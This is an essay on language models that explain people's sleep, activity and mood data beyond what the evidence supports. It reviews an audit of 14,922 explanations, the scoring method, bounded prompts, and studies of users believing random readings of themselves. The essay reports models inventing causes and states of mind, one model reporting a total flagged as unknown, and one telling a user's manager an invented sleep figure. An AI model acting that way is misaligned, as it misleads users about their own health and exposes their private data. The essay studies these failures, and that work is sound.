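# When AI explanations of personal data go beyond the evidence: what users tolerate and how inferences can be kept within bounds

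## How an explanation of personal data can outrun the data

Personal data are records of a person's life, such as hours slept, steps, heart rate, messages, photos and past chats with an AI assistant. Phones and wearable devices collect many of them automatically, a practice researchers call personal sensing. For most of the history of self-tracking, software turned these records into charts and left people to interpret them. Products that use large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, now also write interpretations, for instance explaining why a night's sleep was short or a run was slow. An interpretation overreaches when it claims more than the available evidence supports. The claim may still be true, which is one reason overreach is hard to spot.

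### From charts to explanations

*A Stage-Based Model of Personal Informatics Systems* (Li, Dey and Forlizzi, 2010) describes an older arrangement, in which users interpreted their own data. It draws on a survey of 68 people who tracked themselves, most of them enthusiasts, and divides the activity into five stages: preparation, collection, integration (getting the data into a form that someone can look at), reflection and action. During reflection, users looked through lists or explored visualizations. Five of the 68 reported trouble with interpretation, and three complained that the data came without context. Li and colleagues expected software to take over more of the work at every stage, and they warned designers that this could bring inaccurate automated analysis and a loss of user control.

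*GPTCoach* (2024), a paper on an exercise coach that uses a language model, noted that nearly all commercial fitness trackers still relied on statistics and visualizations, and that many systems were designed on the assumption that seeing the data would be enough to make users reflect on it.

In October 2024 the fitness platform Strava added a feature called Athlete Intelligence, which writes a short account of each workout from pace, heart rate, elevation and similar measures, and compares it with the previous month. The text appears below the basic numbers whether or not the user asks for it. Shalawadi, Wester and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets to Interpret the Workout?*, read 297 threads and 5,692 comments about it on Strava's Reddit forum. Many commenters complained that the feature put the chart into words and stopped there. They wanted the reasons behind the numbers. (People who post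 about a feature on Reddit are hardly a fair sample of its users, but the complaint is specific enough to take seriously.)

Much larger companies now offer explanations. Google took its Health Coach out of preview in May 2026, promising that it "connects the dots" across sleep, fitness, location, weather and medical records. In July, OpenAI announced in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that users in the United States can let ChatGPT draw on their medical records and Apple Health data to explore how sleep and activity relate to their routine. OpenAI also warned that the connected information may be incomplete or out of date. Schwartz (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android* that the service reached Android in November.

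*Reflective Computing* (2026) argues that when a system explains a person's data for them, they no longer do the noticing that would have prompted them to reflect.

### One record, five steps

Suppose a woman walks far fewer steps than normal on a Tuesday, and that night her watch logs 5 hours of sleep instead of her usual 7. She has not connected her calendar. She asks an assistant why she slept badly. An answer that only reports what is in her data is an observation. Any conclusion about her that is not in the data is an inference, and some inferences need much more evidence than others.

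| Step | Possible answer | Further evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | "You slept 5 hours. You usually sleep 7." | None, provided the watch measured correctly |
| Pattern | "You sleep less after days with little walking." | Many nights, after active days as well as inactive ones |
| Cause | "You slept badly because you hardly moved." | Something to rule out the late coffee, the noise, the early alarm or the fever; best of all, a trial in which she varies her walking and keeps the rest steady |
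| Mental state | "You were stressed." | Her own report from that day, or a signal that someone has already checked against her reports |
| Diagnosis | "You are developing insomnia." | A history over weeks or months, effects on her daily life, and a clinician's assessment of other explanations |

Even the observation that an explanation starts from can be wrong. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited explanations that language models wrote for unusual days in college students' phone and wearable records. In one example, the data marked a day as one of poor sleep, but the processed value was 25.67 hours. The model described this value as unusual for the student and then offered possible mechanisms.

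Identifying a pattern requires a fair comparison, which a single night doesn't provide. If the woman normally sleeps anywhere from 5 to 9 hours, there is not much to explain. Strava's summaries also lacked a fair comparison. They correctly described uphill runs as "slower than usual" but did not use the platform's elevation data, so runners read a hill as a poor performance. Shalawadi and colleagues concluded that the friction came mostly from this kind of framing and much less from wrong feedback.

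A fluent answer goes furthest beyond its evidence when it names a cause. The woman's record contains two facts, and dozens of ordinary events fit both. The missing calendar is not evidence of a busy day or an empty one. If she connects it and it shows a deadline on Wednesday, the explanation will sound much better, but the calendar entry will not establish that she lay awake over the deadline. Zhu and colleagues place the greatest risk in this situation, where the data are rich enough to support a plausible story but too thin to establish a cause.

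Stress is even further from the data, because neither the watch nor the calendar records it. A diagnosis is a different kind of claim, with its own criteria. Chronic insomnia usually requires trouble sleeping on at least three nights a week over three months, with consequences during the day, so a single night cannot establish it. Companies acknowledge this limit. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, for example, describes the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". But an individual answer can still come close to a diagnosis by using a phrase such as "consistent with burnout".

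### How likely is stress after a short night?

An inference can sound reasonable and still be weak. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the woman is stressed on 20% of days, and that short nights follow 30% of her stressed days and 15% of her other days. Short nights are then twice as common after stressed days, but only one in three short nights follows a stressed day.

Out of 100 days, 20 are stressed, and 6 of those end in a short night. The remaining 80 days produce 12 short nights. That makes 18 short nights in all, of which 6 followed stress:

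P(stress | short night) = (0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.15) = 0.06 / 0.18 = 1/3

An assistant that blamed stress for every short night would therefore name a stressed day correctly 6 times and wrongly 12 times. Stressed days are too rare for a doubled rate of short nights to make up the difference. A short night would more likely than not follow a stressed day only if short nights were more than four times as common after stressed days as after other days.

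A stressed day before a short night also doesn't show that stress was the cause. Six of the 20 stressed days ended in a short night, but 3 would have done so anyway at the ordinary rate of 15%. Even if stress caused all the extra short nights, it would account for only about 3 of the 18. It may account for none, because a sick child could both make the day stressful and wake the mother at night. In that case, a calmer day would not have lengthened her sleep.

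All of this requires numbers that the assistant in the example doesn't have. It has one night of sleep data and one step count. Finding out how often the woman is stressed, and how she sleeps when she is, would require her to rate her stress every day for some months. The low step count strengthens the case for stress only if she walks less under stress than at other times, and some people walk more.

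### Hallucination, hedging and intrusion

Zhu and colleagues use the term "epistemic overreach" for an explanation that goes beyond the data. They score each explanation from 0 to 1, based on the share of 16 yes-or-no checks for overreach that it fails. Epistemic overreach is easily confused with some better-known problems.

A factual hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. TechRadar's *‘All of these states are made up’*, from August 2026, relays a Reddit user's complaint that a workout summary in the Google Health app included an analysis of exercise form, which the user's Fitbit model cannot perform. If the complaint is accurate, the summary was plainly wrong, and the owner of the device could tell. An explanation can also overreach when it is true. If the assistant tells the woman that stress shortened her night, and it did, the assistant has still overreached,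 because nothing in the record pointed to stress. Checking the explanation against the evidence would reveal this fault, while checking it against the truth would not. In most cases the evidence is the only check available, since the true cause of an unusual day seldom appears in the data.

As Zhu and colleagues point out, even a hedged claim such as "Your short night may suggest stress" can overreach when the evidence contains no sign of stress. "May" can mean a chance of one in a hundred or one in two. A listener who hears stress mentioned, and not noise or coffee, will also assume that the assistant had some reason to pick it. One can object that this standard is too strict, since friends often guess aloud about each other and a guess can start a useful train of thought. That seems right for an open question such as "Was anything different on Tuesday?", which invites the user to supply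 what the record lacks without suggesting a cause.

Privacy intrusion is a separate problem, because a well-supported inference can still be unwelcome. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), 18 ChatGPT users rated 215 inferences from their own chats and were uncomfortable with 15 that they judged accurate. Collecting more evidence to support an inference can also increase the intrusion. Daily stress ratings, a calendar and a location history would give the woman's assistant a better basis for an explanation, but they would also reveal much more about her life.

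### Memory and inference

With chat assistants, it matters whether a statement about the user came from the user. Monteiro and colleagues define memory as facts that a system extracts from what someone has typed and later recalls, word for word or in paraphrase. They define inference as drawing conclusions that the person never stated. In their example, Alice asks a chatbot to help with a short email requesting sick leave from her manager. Her request can become a memory. Conclusions about her position at work, her relationship with the manager and her health are inferences, and a model can attempt all of them from general knowledge of how offices work.

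A diagram of their software shows a similar case in which the inference goes further. A user mentions waking up with a fever again and says she can send a client handoff that night. The software infers, with 78% confidence, that she may feel work pressure while sick. That figure looks like the one-third in the stress calculation, but the model assigned it rather than deriving it from a count of comparable cases.

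An assistant's memory can also mix inferences with what the user reported. OpenAI states that ChatGPT can create memories from conversations about health, though not directly from connected medical records or Apple Health data. Once an assistant has told the woman that stress shortened her sleep by two hours, and she has discussed her week as if that were true, the guess is part of a conversation. If the assistant then saves the guess as a memory, it could later treat it as something she had reported herself.

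### Bounded interpretation, tolerance and trust

Zhu and colleagues tried to obtain bounded interpretations by prompting models to restrict claims to the listed evidence, acknowledge missing data, separate observation from inference and express uncertainty where support was weak. They also propose that apps should separately display what the system observed, what was missing, what the data weakly suggest and what nobody can conclude from them.

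A bounded answer about the woman's Tuesday might be: "You slept 5 hours, compared with your usual 7, after a day with few steps. I don't have your calendar or any note of how you felt. This record cannot show why the night was short." The part for weak suggestions is rightly empty, although designers of an app with a box for suggestions will be tempted to fill it every morning.

An explanation that stays within the data can still be unhelpful or wrong. Zhu and colleagues did not test users, so they leave open whether people would find such explanations helpful. Strava's users mocked summaries that told them what they could already see, and nicknamed the feature "Captain Obvious". But the runners also complained that the summary ignored a hill that was in the data. Mentioning the hill would have stayed within the evidence and told them more than "slower than usual" did.

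User tolerance is how far a person accepts an inference about themselves, as shown by comfort, use, correction or rejection. It is a poor guide to accuracy, because the woman might accept that she is "resilient under pressure" on no evidence and resent a correct remark about her drinking. Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability warrants. Within a single answer, that can mean taking the 5 hours more or less at face value while treating the stress as a guess with a one-in-three chance of being right.

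A user can be comfortable with an accurate explanation and still come to trust the assistant too much. Suppose the assistant's first explanation blames stress for a short night that happened to follow a stressed day, as 6 of the 18 short nights did. The woman recognises herself in it, is glad of the insight and believes the next explanation more readily, though two out of three such explanations will name stress after a day without any. She could correct her trust by checking the explanations, but she would need her own record of which days were stressful, and even that would not show her what had kept her awake.

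## An audit of 14,922 explanations of unusual days

In an audit published in May 2026, Zhu and colleagues examined how often language models go beyond the evidence when they explain someone's data. They had three models explain 829 unusual days in real students' records and compared each explanation with the evidence the model had received.

### The days, the evidence and the prompts

The records come from three existing collections of phone and wearable data on American college students. StudentLife followed 48 students at Dartmouth College through one ten-week term. CollegeExperience, also from Dartmouth, followed 215 students over several years, and GLOBEM covers 497 students at the University of Washington in four groups. Not every student had a suitable day, so the audit draws on 45 students from StudentLife, 150 from CollegeExperience and 237 from GLOBEM.

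For each student, the researchers computed a running baseline of activity, sleep and mood. They counted a day as unusual when one of these fell at least one standard deviation below the baseline (the standard deviation measures how much a person's days normally vary). They sampled up to 100 days per measure from each collection. StudentLife had only 29 suitable days of low mood, so the total is 829 days rather than 900.

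Each model received data on the unusual day, the two days before it and the student's baseline, at one of three levels of evidence. The lowest level included activity, sleep and, where available, mood. The middle level added traces of interaction, such as calls, conversations picked up by the microphone, screen use and phone unlocks. The highest level added context, which differed between collections. StudentLife supplied the student's own academic records, with classes, calendar entries and deadlines. The other two supplied location and the university's public term dates, from which a model can infer that exams are near but not whether the student has any.

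Zhu and colleagues also varied the instructions. With the open prompt, they asked each model to explain what "may have contributed to this anomalous day". With the bounded prompt, they made the same request and added six rules: use only the listed evidence, propose no cause that cannot be traced to it, treat absent values as missing, hedge when the evidence is thin, separate observations from interpretations, and respect the order of events.

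The models were Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. Each model generated an explanation of each of the 829 days for every combination of three evidence levels and two prompts, for a total of 14,922 explanations.

### Sixteen checks, applied to one answer

To work out what to look for, the researchers read 100 of the explanations and noted the recurring ways in which they went beyond the data. They combined these notes with known problems in research on phone sensing and arrived at 16 yes-or-no checks in five groups: causes, missing context, confidence, timing and diagnosis. The epistemic overreach (EO) score is the share of checks that an explanation fails:

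EO = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₆) / 16

Each x is 1 if the explanation fails that check and 0 if it passes.

Take the woman whose watch logged 5 hours of sleep after a Tuesday with few steps. Suppose her assistant, which has no calendar and no note of how she felt, writes:

> You slept 5 hours on Tuesday night, two fewer than usual. You had walked very little that day, so you were probably less tired at bedtime. Stress may also have kept you awake. You seem to sleep worse on inactive days.

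| Group | Check: does the explanation… | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | name a cause that the evidence does not support? | Yes: stress |
| Causes | treat something that merely coincided as a cause? | Yes: the low step count |
| Causes | add a mechanism that the data cannot show? | Yes: "less tired at bedtime" |
| Missing context | fail to mention relevant gaps in the evidence? | Yes: no calendar, no note of her mood |
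| Missing context | treat missing data as a sign that nothing happened? | No |
| Missing context | assume circumstances outside the record? | No |
| Confidence | present a guess as clear or likely? | Yes: "probably" |
| Confidence | leave out hedges where the evidence is thin? | No |
| Confidence | draw a broad conclusion from a few days? | Yes: a rule about inactive days |
| Timing | put events in the wrong order? | No |
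| Timing | move evidence to the wrong time? | No |
| Timing | have a later event contribute to an earlier one? | No |
| Timing | give a cause and effect that don't fit the timeline? | No |
| Diagnosis | infer a condition or health problem? | No |
| Diagnosis | infer a state of mind without direct support? | Yes: stress |
| Diagnosis | make the day sound like a serious problem? | No |

Seven failures give a score of 7/16, or 0.438. Three of the GPT-5-nano explanations that Zhu and colleagues print as examples received the same score. The invented answer sounds cautious because every guess in it is hedged with "probably", "may" or "seems". Yet three of its seven failures occur in the words "so you were probably less tired at bedtime", which present a coincidence as a cause, add a mechanism that no sensor recorded, and describe the result as probable.

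Some of these verdicts are debatable. A reader might decide that the answer didn't need to mention the missing calendar, or that "seems" is too weak a hedge for a rule drawn from one night. Changing one verdict moves the score by about 0.06.

### Unsupported causes, confidently stated

With the open prompt, the average explanation scored 0.168 on StudentLife, 0.139 on GLOBEM and 0.142 on CollegeExperience, or between two and three failed checks out of 16. The bounded prompt lowered the averages to 0.098, 0.083 and 0.090, or about one and a half failed checks.

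Unsupported causes were the largest problem in all three collections. Explanations written under the open prompt failed 30% to 39% of the checks on causes, 23% to 26% of those on confidence and 17% to 22% of those on diagnosis. Gaps in the evidence caused few failures, and the models hardly ever got the order of events wrong. The typical explanation got the day and the number right and then added a reason. Overreach was almost the same for low activity, short sleep and low mood (0.149, 0.151 and 0.143). The models attributed low activity to disrupted routines, short sleep to fatigue or stress, and low mood to distress or lost motivation.

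There are large differences between the three models that the combined averages don't show. The table gives the mean EO score under the open prompt, then under the bounded one.

| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.121 → 0.066 | 0.054 → 0.042 | 0.090 → 0.060 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.170 → 0.148 | 0.155 → 0.127 | 0.137 → 0.128 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.214 → 0.080 | 0.207 → 0.080 | 0.200 → 0.082 |
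| All three | 0.168 → 0.098 | 0.139 → 0.083 | 0.142 → 0.090 |

GPT-5-nano overreached most without the rules and improved most with them, by about 60% in every collection. It alone accounts for 64% to 76% of the overall improvement. Qwen improved by 13% on StudentLife, 18% on GLOBEM and 6% on CollegeExperience. The six rules removed about 40% of the overreach overall, as the bottom row shows, but a developer using Qwen would get a much smaller reduction.

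In 5 of the 27 combinations of model, collection and evidence level, the rules raised the score. Two of these increases were with Qwen and are small enough to be chance. The other three were with Llama at the richer evidence levels, where its open explanations had scored only 0.016 to 0.023. Llama's increases are large in percentage terms (51% to 67%) but amount to one more failed check in every four to seven explanations. They are statistically reliable, so the rules did a little harm there.

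The rules can also change an answer's tone without removing the guess. On one StudentLife day, a student had barely moved and had slept 13.86 hours. Under the bounded prompt, Llama wrote that the reason for the low activity could not be determined conclusively, but it still offered interpretations. The answer scored 0.312. Overall, the rules reduced unsupported causes and diagnoses more consistently than they reduced overconfidence.

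One of the rules may even have led to overreach. In the detailed version of the bounded prompt, Zhu and colleagues told the models to call X a cause of Y only if the data contained both. But observing both does not show that one caused the other. The woman's record contains few steps and little sleep, so under this rule her assistant could say that one caused the other, and the judge would then mark the answer down for treating a coincidence as a cause. A better rule would require some sign that Y changes when X does and that nothing else explains the change, which three days of data can almost never provide.

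### Why more evidence did not reliably help

Giving the models more evidence, such as a calendar, a call log and a location history, did not consistently reduce guessing. On StudentLife, the open explanations scored 0.170 with the least evidence and 0.168 with the most. Scores fell on GLOBEM (from 0.164 to 0.125) and on CollegeExperience (from 0.165 to 0.102), but much of that fall comes from Llama, whose average on CollegeExperience dropped from 0.131 to 0.016. Qwen's scores also fell. GPT-5-nano's scores rose slightly in all three collections and also rose under the bounded prompt, for example from 0.064 to 0.089 on GLOBEM.

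Zhu and colleagues interpret Llama's low scores as caution. They may be right, but a model with 3 billion parameters may also do little more than repeat the numbers when given a long block of data. One bounded Llama explanation that scored a perfect 0 listed the day's activity, sleep and mood, with a note that sleep was below the baseline. The checks do not measure usefulness, so the audit cannot distinguish a careful explanation from an empty one.

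For the other two models, I find the researchers' explanation that richer data encourage plausible stories more persuasive. StudentLife, which includes deadlines and classes, had the highest open-prompt average of the three collections.

The audit's design suggests a more basic reason. The richer levels added more kinds of data about the same three days, but no more days. Finding out whether a student sleeps badly before deadlines takes data from many nights before deadlines and many ordinary nights, and adding sensors on the same few days can't replace that. A model given six months of sleep data and nothing else would have been better able to say something true about the student's patterns. The audit therefore leaves open whether a longer record would reduce overreach.

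The X-and-Y rule would worsen the problem as signals are added, because each one is another observed X that the rule allows as a cause. This would fit the slight rise in GPT-5-nano's bounded scores, but nobody has tested this explanation by rewording the rule.

### How far to trust the scores

It is partly fair to object that the researchers asked for causes and then penalised the models for naming them. Both prompts ask the model to explain what may have contributed to the day, and a model that does so will usually fail at least one check. But people who use these products also ask why they slept badly, and an assistant has to handle the question in that form. Even the open prompt included reminders to flag weak evidence, separate observations from interpretations and avoid unwarranted causal certainty. A user who types "why did I sleep so badly?" supplies none of these, so the open scores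 may well underestimate everyday overreach. The same reminders probably explain part of the low failure rate on missing data.

A harder problem is the choice of days. If a person's sleep followed a normal distribution, about 16% of nights, or about 58 a year, would fall at least one standard deviation below average by chance. One of the "anomalous" nights in CollegeExperience was 6 hours long and barely met that threshold. For many such nights the best explanation is that sleep varies, but the researchers had told the models that the day deviated "substantially" from the student's baseline. None of the 16 checks covers whether the day needed a special explanation or whether the reading was possible. GPT-5-nano's account of a 25.67-hour night, which was marked as poor sleep in the processed data, scored 0.375 because of the causes it gave and its confidence. Treating the 25.67 hours as real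 would not have worsened its score.

The score also gives every check the same weight. Putting Monday's walk on Tuesday costs as much as telling a student that a quiet day could be an early sign of depression, though the second mistake could send someone to a doctor or frighten them. And because the four timing checks almost never came up, they mainly dilute the average. Leaving them out would raise StudentLife's open score from 0.168 to 0.224 without changing a word of any explanation. The count of failed checks is also not a count of mistakes, since one bad clause can fail three checks. The scores are best read as comparisons between conditions. (The researchers also report each of the five groups separately, so readers who care mostly about diagnosis can look at that.)

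Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the explanations. The researchers instructed it to use only the evidence in each case and no general knowledge. To see whether people could apply the same checks, two co-authors independently scored 100 explanations. They agreed in 75% of cases on whether an explanation overreached at all, and their scores were strongly correlated (0.817, where 1 is perfect). They also agreed on 86.3% of individual checks, but two people who marked failures at random, at the audit's average rate of about 12%, would agree on 79%. On average, their scores for the same explanation differed by 0.091, more than the 0.070 by which the bounded prompt lowered the StudentLife average.

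Random disagreement of this size mostly cancels out over thousands of explanations, but a consistent bias in Claude's judgments would not. The reported figures can't rule out such a bias because they compare the two co-authors with each other, not with Claude. *Query-Conditioned Graph Retrieval for Contextualized LLM Reasoning in Personalized Wearable Data* (2026), which describes a system that selects relevant context for questions about wearable data, gives some reason to worry. In its evaluation, human raters agreed poorly with each other, and a model's rankings matched theirs only modestly. Yes-or-no checks should be easier than ranking whole answers, but that is a guess until someone compares Claude's verdicts with people's.

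Claude could also see which prompt had produced each explanation, and might have scored those labelled as bounded more leniently. Hiding the labels and scoring again would be an easy way to check. Such leniency is unlikely to explain GPT-5-nano's improvement, though, because Claude saw the same labels on Qwen's explanations and recorded hardly any improvement on CollegeExperience. If Claude had simply rewarded the label, both models' scores should have fallen.

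### What stronger models do with missing data

All three models in the audit were small, and no one appears to have repeated it with larger ones or used the EO score since. The closest later test covers a narrower skill, recognizing when data are missing. *AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gave nine models 100 questions about ten invented people with 45 days of wearable data each. For five of the questions the data were incomplete, so the only correct answer was "unknown". One of these was about the weekly step total of a person whose record lacked three of the seven days.

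Given the full record, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, three of the strongest models available in late 2026, returned "unknown" all five times, as did two smaller open models from OpenAI. Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral Small 3.1 produced a number each time. Llama-3.3-70B is more than twenty times the size of the Llama model in the audit, so size alone does not stop a model from producing a number instead of "unknown".

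This is good news about strong models, but it rests on only five questions, and the researchers had told every model that "unknown" was an acceptable answer. A missing step count also leaves a visible blank in the table. In the woman's case both numbers are present, and the table has no column for the reason. A model can notice every missing day and still write that stress kept her awake.

*WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested interpretation more directly, with 4,084 multiple-choice questions about the records of 200 real people. Fourteen models scored between 19.6% and 72.9%, where guessing would give 10%. Low accuracy is a reason for caution, but it doesn't measure overreach. Every question had exactly one right answer among ten options, and the researchers excluded people whose data left the answer ambiguous, the people an audit of overreach would most want to include.

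It is therefore unknown whether the strongest current models invent fewer causes than GPT-5-nano did. They follow instructions better, which should make a bounded prompt more effective, but they also write more convincing stories. Running the 829 days through them would be a small job by current standards.

### Showing the evidence in four parts

Zhu and colleagues doubt that prompts alone will solve the problem and propose replacing the single polished paragraph with a four-part display, ranging from what the app observed to what cannot be concluded. Users could also correct or annotate the result when it doesn't match their experience.

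One of the audited days shows how this might look. In March 2019 a CollegeExperience student reported a mood of 4, against a usual score of about 10. The student had slept 11 hours, and the activity data were unavailable. GPT-5-nano, with the open prompt and the richest evidence, wrote an explanation that scored 0.375 and included an unsupported inference about the student's condition. A four-part version could read:

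| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Observed | Your mood score was 4. It is usually about 10. You slept 11 hours, a little more than usual. |
| Missing | Your activity that day. |
| Weakly suggested | Nothing. |
| Cannot be concluded | Why your mood was low, or whether the long sleep had anything to do with it. |

The proposal is sensible, but it is still only a proposal. Its main weakness is that something has to fill in the four parts. If the same language model does it, the model may just move the stress story from the paragraph into the box for weak suggestions, where it will look as if someone had examined it.

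Ordinary code can fill the first two parts. Kodathala and colleagues built a system along these lines, in which a language model turns the user's question into a fixed type of query without seeing the stored data, tested code computes the answer, and the assistant receives a short packet with the result, the person's baseline and any warnings about missing days. The code can compute totals, trends, comparisons and correlations, but it has no operation that returns a cause.

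With these packets, the nine models gave the correct "unknown" in 41 of 45 attempts, up from 31 when they read the raw record. But the assistant still writes the final answer and can ignore what it receives. One packet listed 29,680 steps, with a note that this covered only four of seven days and that the true total was therefore unknown. Mistral Small 3.1 answered "unknown", but Llama-3.3-70B reported 29,680. On records from real Fitbit users, six open models did worse with the packets, recognising an unanswerable question in 3 of 48 attempts, against 12 with the raw data. Withholding data also does not stop a model from inventing it. In a privacy test, a model that had received no sleep figure told the user's manager that the user had slept "about 5 hours".

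The box for weak suggestions needs a minimum standard of evidence, which could start with the method Lee and colleagues used to find reliable patterns for their questions. They accepted a link between two signals only if the correlation was at least 0.5 in size and had the same sign in both halves of a 28-day window. The link also had to hold when any single day was removed and reappear in at least 80% of random resamples. They also paired signals from unrelated people to see how often the same pattern appeared. An app that applied such tests would leave the box empty on most mornings. Any link that passed would still be a correlation, so the app should say no more than "you tend to sleep less after inactive days".

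### Citations, fixed formats and later checks

Zhu and colleagues also list remedies for others to test, including citing evidence, controlling the output format more tightly and checking each claim before the user sees it.

Results from medicine suggest that requiring evidence for every sentence is, by itself, a weak remedy for unsupported claims. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 questions from clinical guidelines and required them to back every claim with a word-for-word quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. For GPT-5.4, the share of fully supported claims was 75.6%. Most of the remaining claims had partial support, and often the model had quoted too little text. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations,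 the share of fully supported claims from Claude Opus 5 rose to 85.1%.

That kind of repair works only if the source contains the support. A clinical guideline may well state that a drug lowers blood pressure, but the woman's watch has no record of why she was awake. If her assistant attached her step count to the sentence about being less tired at bedtime, the citation would be accurate, but the "so" would still be unsupported. The citation might even do harm, because a reader who finds the number correct may assume the rest has been checked too. Citations are useful for the observed part of an explanation, where a reader can compare a number with the record.

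A fixed format can limit overreach further if it leaves no place for a cause. An app could let a model choose among approved sentence types (a value, a comparison, a gap, an open question) and fill in the blanks from computed results. This would prevent nearly all of the overreach in the audit. It would also make the assistant duller, and people who ask why something happened will notice that it never gives a cause. The open question is the most promising type because it may help the woman remember the late coffee.

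Checking an explanation after the model has written it gives the model more freedom in its wording. *WEQA* (2026) describes a question-answering system for wearable data that chooses analysis tools for each question and audits its responses against outside knowledge. In a blinded study, 12 medical experts and 8 users found its answers more useful and clinically sounder than those of other systems. That result reflects the whole system, and it is unclear how much the audit contributed. Outside knowledge is also the wrong standard for detecting overreach. An auditor who consulted the medical literature could accept "Inactivity can make it harder to fall asleep" as a reasonable general statement, although nothing shows that it happened to this woman on this Tuesday. A check for overreach has to compare each claim with her own record.

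A second model could apply the 16 checks to a draft, mark each sentence that fails and have it deleted. Deletion matters because a revision that only adds "may" will often leave the unsupported cause in place. Two careful researchers disagreed about one explanation in four, so such a filter would miss some overreach and delete some harmless remarks. Those mistakes seem worth accepting to catch unsupported claims about burnout, but may not be for remarks about a hilly run.

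### The comparison still missing

All of this assumes that users are better off with bounded explanations. As a next step, Zhu and colleagues suggest showing people an open and a bounded explanation of the same day, letting them inspect the evidence, and asking which is more useful, more trustworthy and better matched to the data. No such study seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

In the nearest experiment, described in *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants fact-checked claims with the help of an AI system. They saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict or no explanation, and all could open the underlying evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which reports what appears to be the same experiment, found that the type of explanation made no difference to people's confidence in their decisions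 (5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale) or to how much they said they relied on the system. Judging strangers' factual claims is very different from interpreting one's own bad night, so this is weak evidence of what the woman would do, but it suggests that explaining uncertainty well may change less than designers hope. Blunter warnings can have an effect. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that more specific messages about risk generally lowered people's trust in chatbots for health questions, compared with a generic disclaimer.

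A side-by-side study of personal explanations would need to measure more than which version participants prefer. People readily accept even baseless descriptions of themselves, so participants might choose the open version for that reason. It would help to have them keep a short diary that the models have no access to. On some days the diary would name a likely reason for a bad night, such as a crying baby or a late train. The researchers could then check whether participants who had read an explanation about stress still remembered the reason in their diary.

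## Experiments in which people believed random or false readings of themselves

The audit compared explanations with data and involved no users. To test whether people notice when an interpretation has no evidence behind it, researchers have given them random or invented readings of themselves. These experiments are old by AI standards, and none used a language model. The systems produced a score, a label or a moving needle rather than a paragraph. But like the woman with the short night, their users had to compare a machine's account of them with what they already knew.

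### A mood meter that moved at random

In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017) asked 12 people to write about three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally. The web page showed a gauge, the "E-meter", with a note that an algorithm was assessing how positive or negative the writing was. The program actually ignored the meaning of the text. Each time the writer typed a word of more than four letters, the gauge moved at random, with a slight bias that made it drift towards positive or negative over a few paragraphs. Skipping short words such as "is" and "the" made the program seem sensible.

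Participants then rated the meter's accuracy from 1 to 7. The median was 5, "slightly accurate", and nearly twice as many people called it accurate as called it inaccurate. Four of the 12 participants were acquaintances of the researchers, and the other eight were volunteers from a Reddit forum. The researchers adjusted the system after each of the four acquaintances used it. Springer and colleagues call the study a small pilot, and the median might well have been different with another dozen people.

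The ratings alone are also limited evidence that participants were gullible, because a meter that moves up or down at random will match the writer's mood about half the time. Someone who described a bad week and saw the meter fall had no particular reason to doubt it. Participants' responses to mismatches are more revealing. One explained that they "did not give it enough to work with". Another, who had written about two happy events and one unhappy one, first called the meter somewhat inaccurate but had decided it was "rather accurate" by the end of the next sentence.

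Three participants wrote as if the meter could detect the real feelings behind their text. One of them rated the mood of their own writing as 3 and read the meter's rating as 1. This person treated the error as an insight, writing that the text alone should have scored close to neutral or only slightly negative, but that the week had been emotionally hard.

Many participants tested the meter. One typed "father" and "trust", saw the needle rise both times, and took this as a sign that it recognised pleasant words. This participant, the clearest doubter in the study, also became convinced that the meter was wrong, but still described how it had met their expectations. A random needle rises twice in a row a quarter of the time. Typing "father" five times would have been a much better test, because a random needle moves the same way all five times only about 6% of the time.

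A similar test works on a chat assistant. If the woman asks about the same night in three new conversations and gets three different explanations, such as stress, screen time and the weather, her record did not determine the answer. Three identical answers would be much weaker evidence that it did, since a model may give stress as the cause whatever the record shows.

Springer and colleagues connect their result with an earlier program, KnowMe, which wrote a short paragraph about a person's character from their social media posts. Users found the paragraph hard to correct even where they disagreed with it. "At the end of the day, that's who the system says I am," one said. KnowMe analysed real text, so parts of its descriptions may have been right. Users' reluctance to correct the rest is harder to excuse, since the paragraph described their own personality.

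### One signal, two labels

*On Being Told How We Feel* (Hollis, Pekurovsky and colleagues, 2018) began with a survey of 188 people. Respondents showed strong interest in automatic tracking of stress and emotion, and many expected such a system to measure their emotional experiences objectively.

For her dissertation, *On Being ‘Fitter, Happier, and More Productive’* (2018), Hollis had respondents choose up to three kinds of data from a list of 14 and name their main motive for tracking each one. Most people who wanted to track their use of time (79.4%) or their calories (63.2%) mainly hoped to reach a goal or improve. For emotions, 63.3% mainly wanted to understand themselves better or see how their feelings related to other things, as did 42.4% for stress. One respondent wrote, "Sometimes i cannot tell even my own emotions," and someone who buys a device for that reason would have difficulty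 noticing when it is wrong.

The experiment that followed had 64 participants and used electrodermal activity, the small changes in how well skin conducts electricity as a person sweats. People sweat more when they are excited as well as when they are afraid, so the signal indicates arousal but not whether it is pleasant. Hollis and colleagues presented the signal as a sign of being "alert and engaged", as a sign of being "stressed", or with no label. The labels significantly changed how participants perceived their own emotions. Participants described how they had tested the system, but they still deferred to it, and some overrode their own judgment because they believed it had privileged access to their feelings.

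In the five steps from observation to diagnosis, a rise in skin conductance is an observation and "stressed" is a claim about a mental state. The signal gave no basis for choosing one label over the other, so the inference that participants adopted came from the researchers.

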